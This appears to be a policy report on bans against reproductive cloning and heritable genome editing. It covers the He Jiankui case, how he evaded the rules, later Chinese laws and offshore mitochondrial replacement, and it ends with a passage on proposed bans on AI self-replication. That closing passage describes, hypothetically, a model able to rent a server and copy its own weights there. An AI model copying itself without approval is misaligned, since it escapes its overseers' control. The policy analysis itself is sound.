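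The danger to the child best explains why people clone dogs but not babies. A dog-cloning business can transfer 50 embryos for every puppy, and the customer sees only the puppy. In a human clinic, the patients would go through the miscarriages and stillbirths, and surviving children might be disabled. Hwang, for example, turned to animal cloning after his disgrace. He worked on *Impact of co-transfer of embryos produced by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Son, Jeong and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on cloning Tibetan mastiffs and toy poodles. But the law and professional bodies also treat dogs and babies differently, so we can't conclude from the contrast that danger is the decisive factor. Danger also doesn't deter everyone. Zavos dismissed it, saying that many of the problems seen in animals had been minimised.

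Demand for cloned children is small but real. Zavos said in 2009 that he had received more than 100 serious enquiries, and his price was between $45,000 and $75,000. Boisselier spoke of "huge demand". Both had a reason to exaggerate, but Hunt spent his own money. *Mysteries and unsolved problems of mammalian fertilization and related topics* includes a recollection by a scientist whose team cloned the first mice of a telephone call from a man who had lost his only son and wanted him back. Novak and colleagues mention that somebody cloned an argali, a large wild sheep, for illegal trophy hunting, so animal cloning has already served a tiny, unlawful market. Weak demand can explain why there is no human cloning industry, but it does not explain why there is no known birth of a cloned child, since one determined customer might be enough.

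Demand for cloning is weak partly because there are substitutes. A couple in which the man has no sperm can use a donor's, and doctors can often help men with very few sperm by injecting one directly into an egg. Both options existed before Dolly. For people who want replacement tissue, induced pluripotent stem cells offer a match without an embryo. In July 2026, the longevity enthusiast Bryan Johnson announced that he had cloned himself "as a newborn", but he had only had some of his cells turned into stem cells of this kind (Landymore, 2026, *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*). Greely suggests that genome editing also drew attention away from cloning, because it promised an improved child instead of a copy. None of these alternatives would give parents a copy of a dead child.

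The availability of substitutes is the only one of the five explanations that predicts a fall in interest after 2013, but interest may have fallen less than it seems. Clonaid's announcement brought its parent religion hours of television coverage and hundreds of newspaper articles. Greely writes that people stopped listening to Zavos after years of broken promises and the Hwang scandal. So the announcements probably stopped because they no longer attracted attention. If most of them never involved a real attempt, there is no decline in attempts to explain, and the remaining part of Greely's puzzle is why people with the necessary skill never started.

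### How much credit the bans deserve

The bans deserve almost no credit for the absence of any confirmed human clone before 2013, because nobody had yet shown that they could grow a cloned human embryo far enough to have a realistic chance of a birth. The bans may have driven a few people who wanted to clone humans abroad, but those people would probably have failed at home too.

Since then the bans have probably helped prevent cloning, though less than the danger of the procedure and the lack of interest among capable scientists. Most of the world has no known statute against reproductive cloning, and no verified clone has appeared there either. Where a ban exists, it closes off the most practical route, a licensed clinic. Cloning a child takes a supply of eggs, a skilled embryologist and a dozen or more women willing to carry pregnancies that will mostly fail, and clinic staff who offered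 this in Britain or Australia would risk prison. A law also gives professional bodies a rule to cite and makes investors nervous, as the possibility of one did in Nitro. The number of attempts the bans have prevented is unknown and could be zero.

The bans will face a harder test if cloning becomes reasonably safe, because doctors would have less reason to refuse and more patients might ask for it. Success rates in mice and cattle have already improved greatly. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which opposes cloning, warns that arguments for reproductive liberty may gain ground as worries about safety diminish. If clinics began to offer cloning in countries without a ban but not elsewhere, the effect of the bans would be much clearer.

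## The He Jiankui case

In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA his team had edited when they were embryos. The case involved heritable genome editing, not cloning, but it bears on cloning bans because both practices need the same final step, the transfer of an embryo to a womb, and China had rules against both. He's team broke such a rule and children were born, which no would-be cloner has verifiably done, so the case is the best evidence of how people get around this kind of prohibition and what a government does afterwards.

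### The experiment

He Jiankui trained as a physicist and specialised in reading DNA, not in editing it or in fertility medicine. According to *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019), he earned a doctorate under Michael Deem at Rice University in Texas, spent time in Stephen Quake's laboratory at Stanford, and moved to the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen in 2012.

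The experiment targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. A small percentage of people inherit a version with 32 DNA letters missing and can be immune to the virus. He's team used CRISPR to try to disable the gene in embryos. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), the team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, and two of the women became pregnant. One gave birth to the twins in October 2018 and the other to a single child in 2019. He told the Associated Press that his team had edited 16 of 22 embryos and had used 11 in six attempts before the twin pregnancy.

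The team kept the fathers from infecting their children with HIV by washing the sperm, a method that fertility clinics have used for almost two decades. The editing was not needed for this; its aim was to protect the children from HIV later in life and to spare them the discrimination their fathers had suffered.

He wrote up the results in a paper that no journal published. MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019) printed excerpts with comments from four experts. The unpublished paper claimed that the team had reproduced the natural 32-letter deletion, but its data showed mutations that nobody had seen in people before. CRISPR had changed both copies of the gene in one twin but only one copy in the other, which would give that twin partial resistance at best. The team could have made the same changes in laboratory cells and exposed them to HIV while the embryos stayed frozen,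 but it never did.

The sequencing also suggested that the edits differed from cell to cell, a problem called mosaicism. If so, some of the twins' cells might lack the protective change, and some might carry unwanted changes elsewhere in their DNA. The team reported only one unwanted change, but it had examined a few cells from each embryo, and those could not show what was in the cells that became the child. The gene-editing specialist Kiran Musunuru argued in MIT Technology Review's *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019) that the data proved an attempted edit had gone wrong.

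Greely, one of the four experts, believed that the babies existed and had probably been edited, but he noted that almost all the evidence came from He Jiankui. The court that tried the case later accepted that three edited children had been born, but it published no genetic data on them.

### How the project got through

In March 2017, He applied to the HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital in Shenzhen for ethics approval. In the application, he promised babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera. About five weeks earlier, at a meeting in California, he had said that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". The hospital later denied having approved the project, and prosecutors presented evidence that the team had fabricated the approval certificate.

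Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, explain that a researcher who wanted to run a clinical trial of gene editing needed approval only from the ethics committee of the institution concerned. A forged certificate was so effective because no national body had to see the plan, and so none was in a position to ask the hospital whether the signatures were real.

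He found the couples through a volunteer group for people with HIV. The first two couples came to the university on 10 June 2017 for a 50-minute meeting. One consent form said that the technique might produce a baby "naturally immunized against AIDS", so the couples had some idea of what the team intended. But Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making sense of it all* that the form called the project "AIDS Vaccine Research" and did not explain what might happen if CRISPR cut the DNA in the wrong place. The couples also had a reason to accept almost any terms, because the trial offered fertility treatment and Chinese rules barred people with HIV from getting it. The bioethicists Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu report in The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists* that He paid each couple 280,000 yuan, about $40,000, to keep the trial secret.

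Under the same rule about HIV, the men would have failed the clinic's blood tests. Investigators in Guangdong province found that the team had sent other people to take the tests in their place. The court also found that the team had given false information to doctors, who then implanted edited embryos without knowing it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. The American fertility doctor Jeanne O'Brien thought this plausible. In vitro fertilisation follows the same steps and timetable with or without CRISPR, so He would have needed only one willing embryologist to inject it.

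This is a serious problem for laws that rely on controlling the transfer to the womb. Opponents of research cloning had warned that transfers of cloned embryos would look like any others, and the transfers in He's project evidently did. Fear of losing a licence won't stop a doctor from transferring an embryo that someone else prepared if the doctor suspects nothing.

The source of the funding is less clear. He had received a reported $6 million in start-up money from a Shenzhen programme to attract researchers from abroad, and owned or held shares in several biotechnology companies, but the unpublished paper listed no funder. According to China Daily, the court said He had begun to use embryo editing in 2016 after learning it could be profitable. In August 2017, He asked Steve Lombardi, an American consultant, to look for investors in a company for "genetic medical tourism", to be based in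 China or Thailand.

### The people who kept quiet

Many people could have raised the alarm. Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He, listed about sixty people outside the project who had known or suspected what was happening before the news broke. Cohen reports that this "circle of trust" included a Nobel laureate, business executives, at least one Chinese politician and some authors of an American report on the ethics of gene editing.

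The Stanford bioethicist William Hurlbut tried to talk He out of the experiment. Quake says that he also discouraged it and then urged his former colleague to get proper ethical approval. But when he heard of the pregnancy in April 2018, he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who was advising one of He's companies at the time, wrote that the experiment put the child's health at risk for no real medical need, and asked not to be "kept in the loop". Yu Jun, a prominent Chinese geneticist, sat in on the first consent meeting. Yu told Cohen that he had not known of any plan to implant the embryos and that what was happening in the room was not his business.

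Some of those who knew later said they had been unsure what He really intended (Kofler 2019, *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*). Chen and colleagues suggest other reasons for the silence: scientists treat correspondence as confidential, people who report colleagues can lose collaborators, and foreigners may not have known which Chinese authority to contact. They still hold that scientists have a professional duty to report serious misconduct, and that those who stayed silent share some of the blame, because exposure would almost certainly have stopped the experiment.

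The effect of a report would have depended on its date. Lombardi knew of the plan by August 2017, early enough for a report to prevent the twins' birth. The colleagues who first heard in April 2018 were too late for that, but they could probably have prevented the third child's birth, since that pregnancy was still at an early stage in November. In both cases the Chinese authorities would have had to act on the warning, and they might have hesitated because He belonged to a prestigious government talent programme and had appeared on state television as a scientific success.

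Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, proposed an international body to which people who knew of such experiments could report them. This would help a scientist in California who doesn't know whom to contact in Shenzhen. It would do little about people like Lombardi, who thought embryo editing was inevitable and was looking for investors.

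### The rules in 2018 and the trial

No Chinese law dealt directly with heritable genome editing when He's team began. The clearest rule was a ban on implanting a genetically modified embryo in a woman, in the *Ethical Guidelines for Research on Human Embryonic Stem Cells*, which two ministries had issued in 2003, but it was not binding. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, note that a breach led to no specific charge or sentence. Penalties under the related administrative regulations were often only a warning or a notice of criticism.

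In January 2019, the Guangdong investigators announced that He had done something "banned in China". Prosecutors then had to find a crime that fitted it. *The First Case of Human Genome Editing* (Sergeev, 2019), written before the trial, considered illegal medical practice, forgery of documents and fraud as possible charges under Chinese criminal law. Prosecutors chose illegal medical practice under Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which punishes people who practise medicine without a licence. Neither He nor the two colleagues on trial with him had one.

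On 30 December 2019, the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen convicted all three, who had pleaded guilty. It sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan. Health officials banned them from working in assisted reproduction for life, and the science ministry barred them from public research funding.

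Lei and Qiu welcomed the punishment but called it "ridiculous" to reduce the affair to unlicensed medicine. The court had also listed wrongs that violated regulations and ethical norms but were not crimes, such as using an unproven technique on embryos and breaking research ethics. Lei and Qiu thought the judges might have listed these to fill the gap in the law, and they considered that effort extraordinary and praiseworthy.

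In The Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid*, Yuting Zhu and Jonathan Moreno ask what would have happened if He Jiankui's team had been licensed to practise medicine. To convict a doctor of malpractice, prosecutors must show that a patient died or suffered grave harm, and any harm from the edits might not appear for many years. A licensed doctor who did the same might therefore have gone free.

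This also weakens Greely's expectation that governments without a cloning statute would find some other way to prosecute a cloner. China could prosecute He because he lacked a required qualification. The same charge would have failed against someone like Severino Antinori, who ran a fertility clinic when he announced his plans to clone.

### The laws China passed afterwards

The government moved quickly once the scandal broke. The table sets the main rules on either side of it.

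| Year | Rule | What it requires | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Guidelines on embryonic stem cell research | No implantation of a modified embryo | Not binding |
| 2016 | Measures on ethical review | Approval by the institution's ethics committee | Administrative |
| 2020 | Civil Code, Article 1009 | Work on human genes and embryos must obey the law, respect ethics and not endanger health | Civil liability |
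| 2021 | New offence in the Criminal Law | No implantation of an edited or cloned embryo | Up to seven years in prison |
| 2023 | Revised measures on ethical review | Review of a wider range of research | Administrative penalties |
| 2024 | Guidelines on genome editing research | No clinical research on heritable editing for now | Guidance |

The criminal provision makes the largest difference. It forbids implanting an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. Serious cases carry up to three years in prison, and especially serious ones three to seven. Zhu and Moreno describe it as a form of illegal medical practice, but *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* (Li, 2026) treats it as a separate offence. If Li is right, a licensed doctor can commit it too, and prosecutors no longer need to prove harm to a patient.

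The 2024 guidelines call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible" but leave room to allow it later if scientists resolve the safety questions and society broadly agrees. Zou and colleagues find the guidelines more supportive of innovation than earlier policies.

Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, criticised the 2023 measures soon after they appeared. She said in Times Higher Education's *China 'must close gene editing loopholes'* (2023) that they did not cover research funded by companies, philanthropists or crowdfunding, and that it was unclear who would oversee genome editing done with such money. The loophole is narrower for embryos, because the criminal provision applies whoever pays. It matters more for laboratory work that stops short of implantation and for experimental treatments of patients. He Jiankui was already promoting a privately funded trial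 of one such treatment when Zhang spoke.

There are also weaknesses in enforcement. Peng and colleagues complain that several national agencies share responsibility and none is clearly in charge. Li adds that evidence is hard to collect in such a specialised field. Censors have also weakened public scrutiny by suppressing discussion of the case. In Li's survey of 1,080 people, only 12% of those with the least education had heard of the edited babies, compared with 44% of those with the most.

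### The call for a moratorium

In March 2019, Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. Zhang and Charpentier had helped to develop CRISPR. The group wanted each government to promise not to approve any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each would decide for itself. It did not ask for a treaty or a permanent ban. Laboratory research on embryos could continue, as could treatments whose effects patients would not pass on to their children.

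Such a promise would not have stopped He, because no government had approved the experiment, but it could have removed some of the ambiguity that He exploited. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit had called clinical use irresponsible until it was safe and society broadly accepted it. In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies said that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria. Even after the twins' birth, the organisers of the next summit said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials. A researcher who wanted to go ahead could read these statements as a list of conditions to meet. Hurlbut later similarly excused the people who had stayed silent by saying that they "weren't clear what to do".

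The law professor Kerry Macintosh opposed the proposal in a 2019 article on the downsides of a global moratorium. A moratorium would delay not only frivolous uses but also the correction of serious single-gene diseases, which she expects American legislators to tolerate. Temporary bans can also last much longer than planned. Israel's law against reproductive cloning also covers heritable modification, and Sergeev found that parliament had extended it from 2009 to 2020. Russia's moratorium on cloning, by contrast, lapsed. A ban with a fixed term may therefore be extended repeatedly, or it may expire while the danger remains.

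### He Jiankui after prison

He left prison in April 2022 and returned to research within a year. His first project was a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The therapy would treat patients without changing their descendants' genes. He told Connolly, of *The Spectator*, that Chinese investors and donors were funding a new laboratory in Beijing, and that he would not implant another edited embryo until the practice was legal and society had accepted it.

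By 2025, He Jiankui was again planning to edit embryos, this time to prevent Alzheimer's disease in future generations. Al-Sibai's *Rogue Scientist Who Gene-Hacked Human Babies Gear Up for More Human Experiments* reports that he named South Africa as a possible place for human trials and said, "So far, I don't need to apologize to anyone." An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society reports that he would not name his backers and quotes a message he posted that March: "Ethics is holding back scientific innovation and progress."

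His circumstances are hard to establish. Another article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society reports that he has no laboratory, and he says there that the government has confiscated his passport, which would prevent him from traveling to South Africa. But WIRED's *Baby Maker*, from the spring of 2026, describes an independent laboratory in the south of Beijing. He told the magazine that a drug company had taken on the Duchenne work and that funders were eager to help, though he had published no results from that work.

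### Detection and deterrence

A journalist, not a regulator, hospital or university, exposed the experiment. In November 2018, more than a month before He Jiankui planned to announce it, Antonio Regalado found a description of the project in China's public register of clinical trials. He Jiankui had entered it there on 8 November, after the twins' birth, and Greely suspects he did so to make the paper easier to publish. *MIT Technology Review* ran Regalado's story on 26 November, about 17 months after the first couples had agreed to take part.

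The discovery therefore depended on He's wish for scientific credit. A doctor who edited an embryo for a wealthy client and didn't plan to publish would have had no reason to register anything. A child born from that embryo would also be harder to identify than a clone, because no donor's DNA would match the child's, and a small edit could pass for a natural mutation unless someone knew which gene to examine.

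A death in an ordinary gene-editing trial suggests that oversight in China is still slow to detect problems. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the authorities fired two researchers and disciplined several others. The researchers had failed to flag warning signs from a safety study in primates and had left the child's death out of their paper. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) adds that she had died the year before, after treatment for a condition that was not life-threatening. The trial did not involve editing embryos, so the 2021 offence did not apply.

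The 2003 rules did not deter He, although the forged certificate and substituted blood tests show that he knew he was evading rules. He seems to have expected any punishment to matter less than the acclaim. He had hired Ferrell, prepared videos and promised the Associated Press an exclusive story. He had some reason to expect acclaim. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, first celebrated the twins on its website as a "historical breakthrough" and deleted the article only after the condemnation began.

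Prison may have deterred other scientists. Greely told the Financial Times, in *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026), that hundreds or even thousands of scientists could have done the experiment if they had had "the money and stupidity". The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov openly wanted to do something similar. In June 2019, while He was under guard awaiting trial, Rebrikov said he would first seek approval from three government agencies, partly to reduce the risk of punishment. Rebrikov did not get approval, and Zou and colleagues report that he has not gone ahead. His case is better evidence of compliance than anything in the record on cloning, because he had the skill and the stated wish to act but held back for lack of permission.

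The 2021 offence came too late to apply to He, but its drafters wrote it with his experiment in mind. It covers cloned embryos as well as edited ones. China had until then relied on ministerial rules against reproductive cloning, so the gene-editing scandal led it to make implanting a cloned embryo punishable by prison.

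## Lawful ways around a prohibition

He Jiankui broke the rules in China and forged a certificate to hide it. Other people who wanted to do restricted things to embryos have looked for lawful ways to do them, by arranging matters so that the rules do not apply. A court can punish someone who breaks a rule, but a legislature has to change the rule to stop people avoiding it. If they avoid it by going abroad, a foreign legislature may have to make the change.

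People can lawfully avoid a prohibition in three main ways. They can carry out the act in a country where it is legal, pay for it privately if the rule applies only to those who spend public money, or describe or design the act so that the wording of the rule does not cover it.

*Towards a Global Germline Ethics* (2021) explains that South Australia once prohibited cloning but defined it as splitting an embryo, so the ban did not cover nuclear transfer, the technique used to create Dolly the sheep. Victoria defined an embryo as existing from syngamy, when the genetic material of sperm and egg combines. Syngamy never happens in nuclear transfer, so the status of a cloned embryo was unclear. Uniform federal laws later replaced both states' definitions.

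### Mitochondrial replacement in New York and Mexico

The best-documented case of avoidance involves mitochondrial replacement, a treatment that combines the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria. Faulty mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child and can be fatal. A daughter born after the treatment would pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so rules against heritable genetic changes may cover the treatment.

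John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, used the technique for a woman who carried a mutation for Leigh syndrome, a fatal neurological disorder. According to *Three-parent babies*, she had lost two children to the disease and miscarried four times. Zhang's team moved the chromosomes from five of her eggs into donor eggs and fertilised them. Four developed far enough to test, and only one of those had normal chromosomes. That one produced a boy. *Mitochondrial Modification Techniques and Ethical Issues* gives his birth date as April 2016.

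Most of the work behind what the press called a Mexican birth took place in New York. Zhang's team handled the eggs and froze the embryo there, then shipped it to an affiliated clinic in Guadalajara, where doctors thawed it and transferred it to the mother. When this became known, Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, had to revisit their analysis of whether the treatment was legal in Mexico. Moving only the transfer abroad also let Zhang use an existing laboratory for the difficult steps.

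In a letter to Zhang on 4 August 2017, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classed the embryo as both a drug and a biological product. The agency's claim to regulate cloning also depends on this kind of classification. Nobody may give such a product to patients in the United States without a licence or an authorised trial, and a company may export it only under certain exemptions. Zhang's company had no authorised trial and had not given the agency the certification or notice that the exemptions required. By the agency's account, exporting the embryo therefore violated American law, even though Zhang used a Mexican clinic.

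The fertility specialist Norbert Gleicher and colleagues wrote that the arrangements "clearly established intent to breach FDA guidelines". *Response first birth following spindle cell transfer* replied that Gleicher's group seemed misinformed about the agency. Gleicher later became an adviser to a company that hoped to edit embryos.

The spending condition that stops the FDA from considering trials of heritable modification played no part in the original treatment, because Congress adopted the condition in December 2015 and BuzzFeed dates the procedure to that summer. But when Zhang asked the FDA in April 2016 for a meeting about a clinical trial, the agency refused because of the condition. Zhang's company had promised not to use the technique in the United States again to support treatment abroad until it had an authorised trial, but it went on advertising the technique, including for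 infertility in older women. Gizmodo's *The FDA Is Cracking Down on the Doctor* reported that the company planned to prepare eggs in the United States and implant them elsewhere, for as much as $100,000. In its letter, the FDA announced no penalty but asked Zhang to reply in writing with the steps he would take to prevent another violation.

The spending condition uses the phrase "heritable genetic modification", which also leaves room to argue that it does not cover mitochondrial replacement. The technique changes no DNA sequence and only combines nuclear and mitochondrial DNA from different women. The US Institute of Medicine recommended limiting it to male embryos because men do not pass on their mitochondria. A clinic that followed this advice could argue that any modification was not heritable. The FDA's letter did not distinguish between male and female embryos, although the child was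 a boy.

### The British licence

Britain changed its law instead, and a clinic in Newcastle has offered mitochondrial donation under licence since 2017. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) decides on each patient separately and approves only those with no other option. It had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025.

The Newcastle team transfers DNA after fertilisation, whereas Zhang's team did so before. It fertilises an egg from the patient and one from a donor, waits 8 to 13 hours, and replaces the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with that of the patient and her partner. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, report that 22 women had their eggs injected with sperm, 19 had fertilised eggs to work with, and eight became pregnant. Seven of those pregnancies had produced eight children, including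 identical twins, and the other was continuing.

A companion paper by McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, describes the children's health. All eight were healthy at birth. Five had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA, and the other three had levels between 5% and 20%, below those that usually cause disease. One child later had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, which doctors treated successfully. Another had a form of epilepsy that went away without treatment. The team could not tell whether the procedure had caused either illness, partly because ordinary fertility treatment also carries a higher risk of heart defects. The team now offers every child born this way a heart examination at three to six months.

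| | New York and Mexico | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Official approval | No authorised US trial | HFEA approval for each patient |
| Children reported | 1 | 8 |
| Faulty mitochondrial DNA | 2% to 9% in the tissues tested | None detected in five children, 5% to 20% in three |
| Published follow-up | Healthy at seven months | Illnesses recorded; two children had normal development tests at about 18 months |
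| Comparison group | None | 39 women who had their embryos tested instead |

The comparison group revealed a drawback that a single case could not have shown. After mitochondrial donation, 20% of embryo transfers led to a pregnancy confirmed by ultrasound, against 39% after embryo testing, and more of the earliest pregnancies failed. The comparison is imperfect because the women in the two groups had different levels of faulty DNA. But Hyslop and colleagues found that some women who had lost a very early pregnancy became pregnant after another transfer, which makes it less likely that the women's health explains the difference.

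Zhang's team described its case in *Live birth derived from oocyte spindle transfer to prevent mitochondrial disease* (2017), which at least let other scientists examine the method. The birth showed that the method could produce a child. The geneticist David Clancy, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to study explaining technique behind first mitochondrial replacement therapy baby*, called the data incomplete and the treatment an experiment on a child who could not consent. Genethique, a site critical of such techniques, objected in *Three-parent IVF* that there was no long-term follow-up. That gap is serious because, in a trial of the same technique for infertility cited by Hyslop and colleagues, one of six babies had 40% to 60% of its mitochondrial DNA from the mother, far more than doctors had intended.

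The British evidence has limits too. Parents can decline the follow-up, and the team could test only tissues that were easy to sample. Drabiak (2025), in *We don't know if the babies born from mitochondrial replacement therapy*, gives the children's ages as six months to a little over two years, though McFarland and colleagues put the oldest at five. On either figure, it is too early to say that they will escape the disease. Still, the licence required a clinic to offer follow-up and gave it a steady supply of cases to learn from, while Zhang's arrangement provided for neither.

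### The companies that want to edit embryos

Since 2025, several American companies have said they want to develop heritable embryo editing, mostly to prevent inherited disease. Because they rely on private money, US limits on federal funding don't stop them from editing embryos in a private laboratory, but the FDA's rules on treating patients apply regardless of who pays.

In August 2025, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her new company, Manhattan Project, wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company soon became Manhattan Genomics and recruited scientific advisers, including Gleicher, but stopped work at the end of the year. Tie blamed a conflict between its founders. Her co-founder Eriona Hysolli said the dispute was over an entity Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial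 Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, also closed in late 2025. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that it was raising money in June for gene editing to prevent disease or enhance desirable traits. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* says that a venture capitalist flew its founder to Honduras, but there is no sign that it set up a clinic there.

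Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. The company intends to offer mitochondrial replacement in the United States if federal or state legislation allows it, and Tie hopes to offer other heritable gene therapies later. She has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way past the federal restrictions. These laws were written to help seriously ill patients get experimental treatments, so her plan depends on describing an intervention in an embryo as treatment for a patient. A state also cannot lift a federal requirement. If the plan worked, it could bypass the trials that normally produce safety data. For now the company is testing its technology on cells in New York, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

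Preventive, in San Francisco, is the best funded of the companies whose finances are known. It has raised about $30 million from investors including the heads of OpenAI, Sam Altman, and of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Brian Armstrong. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that the company wants to find out whether newer editing tools can correct devastating genetic conditions "safely and responsibly". He says in Piquard (2026), *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, that editing could be "one of the most important health technologies of the century" if it proves safe.

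Reports conflict on how close Preventive is to a pregnancy. According to a summary by illuminem, The Wall Street Journal reported that a couple with a genetic disorder had been identified. Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong back embryo editing startup Preventive* reports that Harrington denies working with a couple or preparing to implant an edited embryo, and says the company will publish its laboratory results. NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* reports that the company was looking to the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. Doing laboratory research at home and treating patients abroad would follow Zhang's pattern, though nobody has shown that Preventive has chosen this plan.

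Privately funded work has so far produced laboratory data but no known births. In June 2026, academic and industry scientists led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported altering two genes in human embryos with base editing, which swaps single DNA letters without cutting both strands. They called clinical use premature. The biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha, who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* that the work did not establish safety across the genome. He also noted that the embryos had no disease-causing mutation to fix.

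Scientific societies have mostly opposed the clinical use of heritable genome editing. In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and two other organisations in the field called for a ten-year international moratorium on it. ISCT's *The likely future of heritable human genome editing* (2025) lists unintended edits, mosaicism, the embryo's inability to consent and commercial pressure among the objections. The moratorium would have more influence on scientists who need the societies' approval than on a founder whose investors already accept the controversy.

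### What one permissive country can do

The fullest survey of national rules, published by Baylis and colleagues in 2020, found relevant policy documents in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, though five of them, including the United Arab Emirates, allowed exceptions. The other 21 did not prohibit the practice, but no country explicitly permitted it. The survey identified no relevant document for roughly half the world's countries. The 75 include countries with weak rules, such as the United States, whose rule is a temporary spending condition. China and Japan have since passed criminal laws.

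A country that allowed clinics to treat foreigners would weaken other countries' bans. Patients could travel there, become pregnant and go home. Their own government could punish them only if its law covered what residents do abroad, and it could not undo the birth. The bans would mainly restrict people who could not afford the trip. But a home government could still make this harder. If the FDA enforced its rule against exporting modified embryos, a company would have to build its laboratory abroad and persuade embryologists to move. Governments can also act against clinics that advertise to patients at home.

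How much a permissive country weakens bans elsewhere therefore depends on whom it admits and what it requires. Britain permits mitochondrial donation, but the Newcastle programme is for women living in the United Kingdom, so it has not become a destination for patients avoiding bans at home. The Progress Educational Trust mentions births after mitochondrial donation in Ukraine and Greece, so Mexico was not the only alternative to a British licence.

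A permissive country can also affect the debate in countries that still have a ban. Australia approved mitochondrial donation in 2022, according to *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases*, three years before the Newcastle team published its results. Australian lawmakers had a British model of regulation but little evidence about the children. American supporters of changing the law now have both. If a country licensed embryo editing and recorded what happened to the children, good results would weaken the case for every ban based mainly on safety, and bad results would strengthen it. A clinic that published only its successes could also weaken that case without showing that the procedure was safe.

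## What a ban on AI self-replication would forbid

Proposals to ban AI self-replication are much shorter than the cloning statutes, and most are a sentence or two in a statement by scientists or campaigners. Some would forbid AI systems to copy themselves without permission, and others would forbid anyone to build a system that could. Another approach would ban a whole class of powerful AI systems, whether or not they can copy themselves.

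### The act and the capability

The best-known wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on a list of "red lines", or limits that AI must not cross. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI systems must not be able to "copy or improve" themselves unless a person explicitly approves and helps. This covers exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

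The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025, credits the idea to Chinese and American scientists but words it differently. One of its example red lines would prohibit developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

In practice, the IDAIS statement bans the act of unapproved copying, while the Global Call's example bans the capability to self-copy. Suppose a developer trains a model that knows how to rent a server, move its weights there and run them, but keeps it on machines with no outside connection. The developer complies with the IDAIS statement because the model can't copy itself to another server without a person's help. Under the Global Call's example, the developer broke the rule by creating a model with those skills, even though the machines are secure.

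The IDAIS wording does not make it entirely clear whether the ban would cover the capability to self-replicate or only the act. It uses the phrase "be able to", and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, took it as a ban on a capability. Its article *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists want to prohibit developing systems that "can autonomously replicate". But in the statement, the scientists also ask developers to demonstrate that red lines "will not be crossed", which suits a rule about what systems do. The World Economic Forum (2025) mentions only the act, giving "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of what AI systems must not do.

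The Global Call's example is ambiguous in another way. The words "without explicit human authorization" most naturally describe the copying, so that nobody may build a system that could make unauthorised copies of itself. They could also describe the development, in which case a government could authorise companies to build such systems. The phrase "inasmuch as" creates a similar ambiguity in the UN's declaration on cloning.

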